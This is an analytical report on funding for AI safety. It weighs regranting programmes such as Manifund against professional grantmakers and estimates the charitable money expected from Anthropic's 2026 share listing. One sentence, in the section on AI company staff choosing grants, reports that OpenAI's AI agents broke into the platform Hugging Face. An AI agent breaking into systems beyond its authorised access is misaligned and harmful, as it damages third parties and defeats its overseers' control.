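Supporters of professional funds think regrantors see too little of the field to choose well. EA Funds argues that people who read thousands of applications and follow what happens to them get a better overview than almost any individual donor. They can notice when three groups are proposing the same study, introduce them, and invite applications in areas where nobody is working. Giving What We Can, which advises donors, also generally favours pooled funds run by specialists, though it hasn't yet evaluated the Transformative AI Fund.

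Part-time grantmakers have trouble gaining experience. Most Manifund regrantors made too few grants in the 2025 cycle to learn much about their mistakes. SFF's recommenders do compare a large part of the field, but Mowshowitz thought the process was breaking down because nobody could keep more than 200 applications in mind.

Habryka doubts that grantmaking benefits from specialisation at all. He thinks full-time grantmakers lose touch with the work they are supposed to judge, and that Coefficient did better when more of its staff also published their own research and ideas. The departing manager of the Long-Term Future Fund made a milder version of this argument, writing that the field needs people who notice important things others have missed more than it needs extra hours of grant evaluation, and that full-time grantmaking isn't a good way to develop that ability. The manager conceded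 that dedicated staff are much better at getting through many small applications.

Both sides had an interest in persuading people. EA Funds was raising money for a full-time team, and Habryka was about to launch a platform that depends on part-time evaluators. Neither side has compared the results of full-time and part-time grantmakers.

The advantage of seeing the whole field probably grows with the size of the grant. Before giving Forethought $200,000, a regrantor ought to know which other organisations could have used the money and who else was likely to pay. For a $2,500 grant to a programmer with a promising website, finding this out could easily cost more than a bad grant would waste.

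## Can regranting handle much larger sums?

Manifund's regrantors gave away $2.0 million in the 2025 cycle. Staff at AI companies may soon have thousands of times as much to give. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, listed its shares on 19 November 2026, and many of its employees have promised part of their holdings to charity. But AI safety may not have enough good projects to spend the money on. In its May recruitment post, Coefficient Giving wrote that it still hadn't received good applications to fill many critical gaps, even as it advised dozens of other AI safety funders, some with billions to give.

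### How much money may arrive

The best-known estimate, made by Nan Ransohoff of Stripe in May 2026, is that share listings, mainly by Anthropic and OpenAI, would create about $370 billion in new charitable assets. If donors spent 10 percent of that each year, they would give about $37 billion annually. In *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026), Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, said this was equal to four or five Gates Foundations, but that he had "basically no idea" how much would come to Coefficient.

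The 10 percent figure may be too high. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, argues in AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026) that few technology executives have managed to give their fortunes away. He does expect AI donors to feel more urgency. If these donors spent 5 percent a year instead, the total would be half as large.

Firmer figures for Anthropic have become available since the listing. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes 2026) reports *TechCrunch*'s estimates for the company and its employees, and a separate figure for the seven founders. All values in the table use the listing price of $83 a share.

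| Source | Value | When charities could get it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | $70 billion | No timetable |
| Shares that employees have pledged | $20 billion | Mostly from spring 2027 |
| Anthropic's match for those shares | $46 billion | Depends on the employees' gifts |
| Founders' promise to give away 80 percent of their shares | $112 billion | Not binding, and the founders can't sell for up to a year |

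These values change daily. The first three rows were worth about $156 billion on the first day of trading, when shares were near $95, and $144 billion four days later. That $12 billion drop is more than six times what all the funders on Manifund's list expect to give to AI safety in 2026.

Charities have received little of the money so far. Employees could sell 10 percent of their shares on the first day (Dina, 2026, *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*), but many can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring. Some will then put their shares in donor-advised funds, which have no deadline for passing money on.

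Nobody seems to have published an estimate of how much will go to AI safety. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) suggests that the Public Benefit Fund might make large donations to traditional nonprofits or pay particular groups of people directly, and its main example is workers whom AI puts at risk. Employees may prefer to fund global health or animal welfare. The employees' shares and the match are together worth about $66 billion. As a rough illustration, if donors spent a tenth of that each year, and a tenth of the spending went to AI safety, the field would get $660 million a year, more than a third of what its funders expect to give in 2026.

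### What Manifund wants to do

Manifund argues that regranting is much easier to expand than a foundation, which has to hire, train, manage and learn to trust each new grantmaker. A regranting programme can find a talented person, give them a budget and increase it if they make good grants. *Grantmaking for AI safety*, a guide from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, whose main funder is Coefficient, agrees that grantmaking capacity is the problem and warns that much of the new money might take years to spend.

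Manifund has described two versions of its 2026 programme:

| | $2 million plan | $5 million plan |
|---|---|---|
| Regrantors | 10 to 15 | 35 |
| Starting budgets | $100,000 each | $200,000 for 15 proven regrantors, $50,000 for 20 others |
| Total at the start | $1 million to $1.5 million | $4 million |
| Left over, mainly for increases | $500,000 to $1 million | $1 million |

Manifund has also suggested spreading $2 million more thinly, with $50,000 for each of the 34 people on its wish list. It apparently hasn't announced how much it has raised for any of these plans, or whom it has appointed. Donors gave $7.05 million through its site between January and 1 November 2026, but that total covers all its programmes.

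Manifund also offers "self-funded regranting" to people who have at least $50,000 to give in 2026 and want to choose the grants themselves. Manifund helps them with contracts and payments, sends them proposals, and connects them with other grantmakers online or at optional dinners. In a mixed version, which Manifund piloted with Leo Gao's microgrants, an AI company employee funds part of a regranting budget and other donors fund the rest. It is too early to judge Gao's grants.

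Self-funded regranting could help the field a lot, because each new participant brings both money and judgment. But it doesn't help an engineer who has $300,000 to give and no time to find good projects.

The Falcon Fund is an example of one regrantor taking on a larger budget. Marcus Abramovitch runs it without a salary. It focuses on animal welfare rather than AI safety, although Abramovitch is especially interested in how advanced AI will affect animals. For example, he wants to fund tests of whether AI models encourage harm to them. When Manifund launched the fund in April 2026, it hoped to raise $2 million by the middle of May. At the end of September the fund was offering $500,000 and had made five grants worth $140,000, about one a month. The slow pace might be due to a lack of money, a lack of good projects or high standards, but Manifund hasn't said which.

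### More regrantors or bigger budgets?

Manifund's claim that many people's first $100,000 of grants will beat a professional's last $100,000 is a reason to appoint more regrantors rather than give existing ones more money. But in the $5 million plan, three quarters of the starting money goes to 15 people, who get $200,000 each. Joel Becker doubted that most regrantors could find that much worth funding in a year.

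A larger budget can quickly dilute a regrantor's advantage. For example, a regrantor might know of one $10,000 grant that would do ten times as much good per dollar as a foundation's last grant. The table gives the average good per dollar across the regrantor's whole budget, counting the foundation's last grant as 1.

| Budget | If the other grants match the foundation's last one | If they are a fifth worse |
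|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | 2.8 | 2.6 |
| $200,000 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| $1 million | 1.1 | 0.9 |

Twenty such people with $50,000 each would do much more good than one with $1 million. In the last column, the regrantor does less good than the foundation once the budget passes $460,000. Even with a smaller budget, the donor would do the most good by giving the regrantor $10,000 and the foundation the rest.

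One clear advantage of larger budgets is that regrantors could fund new organisations. Becker's $50,000 was too little to start one, but a regrantor with $200,000 could pay a founder for a year. Coefficient says that finding founders takes far more staff time per dollar than its other grantmaking, so it could benefit from regrantors' help.

Appointing more people works only if enough of them are good at the job and have time for it, and the idle budgets at the Future Fund and Manifund suggest that many don't. Operators also compete for the same experts. Richard Ngo and Oliver Habryka, both on Manifund's wish list for 2026, already evaluate projects for Lightcone Commons, and others on the list work for Coefficient, Longview and Macroscopic. The field gains no capacity if a Coefficient grantmaker spends an evening on regrants instead of Coefficient's queue.

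It would also take 300 regrantors with $100,000 each to give away the $30 million that Coefficient expects one new grantmaker to direct in the first year. Appointing one regrantor is easier than hiring one grantmaker, but appointing 300 is probably harder.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund is the most encouraging example of growth. Its speculators, who can each approve quick grants on their own, shared $4 million when their programme began. According to Manifund, about 40 of them now share roughly $20 million. The Future Fund's regrantors committed over $50 million in about six months. A programme several times larger than Manifund's $5 million plan is therefore feasible. However, both programmes made grants of $500,000 or more, which a foundation could also have made.

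### How much small grants can absorb

Manifund's regrantors have averaged about $15,000 per grant. At that size, spending $660 million a year would take 44,000 grants annually, compared with the 331 they made in about three years. AI safety almost certainly doesn't have 44,000 people or projects worth funding.

It is more realistic for regrantors to handle 5 percent of that money. They would give away $33 million a year in 2,200 grants. The paperwork would be manageable, since BlueDot made about 1,250 grants in the first ten months of 2026. The 5 percent that Manifund asks donors to add would also bring in $1.65 million to pay for staff. Finding enough time to choose the grants would be harder. Becker gave away about $860 per hour of work in 2023. At that rate, $33 million would take about 38,000 hours, or 640 regrantors each working the five hours a month that Manifund asks for.

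Good applicants might run out sooner. In grantmaking.ai's round, reviewers endorsed 91 of the 581 applications, and the $1 million paid for 33 projects. If all 33 were among the 91, funding the other 58 at the same average of about $30,000 would have cost only another $1.8 million. But a larger pot would have attracted more applicants, and many people with good ideas never apply for funding.

Peter Favaloro, who made technical AI safety grants at Coefficient when it was called Open Philanthropy, wrote in a forum comment that a lack of grantmakers had limited its funding. But when his team looked for what it was missing, it was "somewhat surprised" by how few excellent projects were ready to start. More regrantors might find people his team had overlooked, but they can't fund projects nobody has thought of unless they persuade someone to start one.

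Small grants may therefore be able to absorb tens of millions of dollars a year, but probably not hundreds of millions. Most of a much larger sum would have to go to organisations that can each use several million dollars. Donors who want to fund such organisations can use Lightcone Commons, which charges 5 percent and shows them all the applications and nearly all the evaluations before they commit any money.

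Regranting may best help donors spend large sums by helping to start projects that can use the money later, as it did with Timaeus. People who expect to give heavily in 2029 have good reason to fund small experiments now, even if these cost only a hundredth of what they plan to give.

### Should AI company staff choose the grants?

Manifund says many of its best regrantors have worked at AI companies, and that they had taste but used to have little money of their own. They often know which research is useful and who does it well. Neel Nanda and Evan Hubinger supported several promising researchers while working at Google DeepMind and Anthropic, respectively.

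But an Anthropic employee with millions of dollars in shares has a financial interest in the company's success. This matters little for a $16,000 grant to students who need computing power, though it matters more for groups that investigate AI companies or want stricter regulation of them. Even a sincere employee could find a critic of their own employer less convincing than a critic of a rival. In July 2026, after OpenAI's AI agents broke into the developer platform Hugging Face, OpenAI asked the nonprofit Redwood Research to help analyse the breach. Redwood had received $36 million from Coefficient the previous November. Stan (2026) argues in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on how much those companies are worth.

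Some funders have tried to limit this kind of conflict. Astralis takes no money from major AI companies or their employees. By default, Coefficient and its main funding partner give any shares they receive from investing in AI companies to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that they don't profit from the policies they support. Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, Coefficient's main funders, moved their own Anthropic shares into a nonprofit.

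A less drastic solution is for employees to choose technical projects, where their expertise helps most, and let regrantors outside the industry choose the watchdogs and policy groups. Those regrantors would need budgets for several years, because they may hesitate to fund the donors' critics if they have to ask the same donors for money the next year. Manifund would also have to find more policy experts, which it is already trying to do.

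Outside regrantors would still be a small group of experts spending other people's money. Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, which introduces a July 2026 debate between Berger and the political theorist Rob Reich, raises the question of what this giving will mean for democracy. A hundred regrantors would spread decisions more widely than a single foundation's staff would, but the public wouldn't have chosen any of them.

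### What if AI share prices fall?

Chen (2026) wrote the questions in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* for a strategy meeting in October and published them a week after Anthropic's listing, with comments from about five people. He begins by asking how likely leading AI companies are to lose something like 80 percent of their value or revenue within two years. One person reported that Claude had put the chance at 10 percent, and said their own guess would have been higher.

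An 80 percent fall from the listing price would reduce the employees' pledges and the match from $66 billion to about $13 billion. Chen suspects that Jaan Tallinn and Moskovitz are also heavily invested in AI, so other funders would probably lose money at the same time. As in 2022, having a hundred people choose grants would offer little protection if their funding disappeared all at once.

One commenter suggested that this might be all right, since money for AI safety may be worth much less if AI companies have crashed. That makes sense if they crash because AI progress has stalled. But Chen pointed out that a government might shut down Anthropic in favour of a competitor. Anthropic's donors would then lose their money while AI development continued, and the field might need the money more than ever.

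Donors can reduce the risk by selling shares when they are allowed to and holding cash for the grants they have promised. Regranting has an advantage because most regrantors have other jobs, and an operator can cut their budgets without dismissing anyone. Grantees, however, may have given up jobs to do the work, so an operator should have the full amount of a grant in the bank before promising it.
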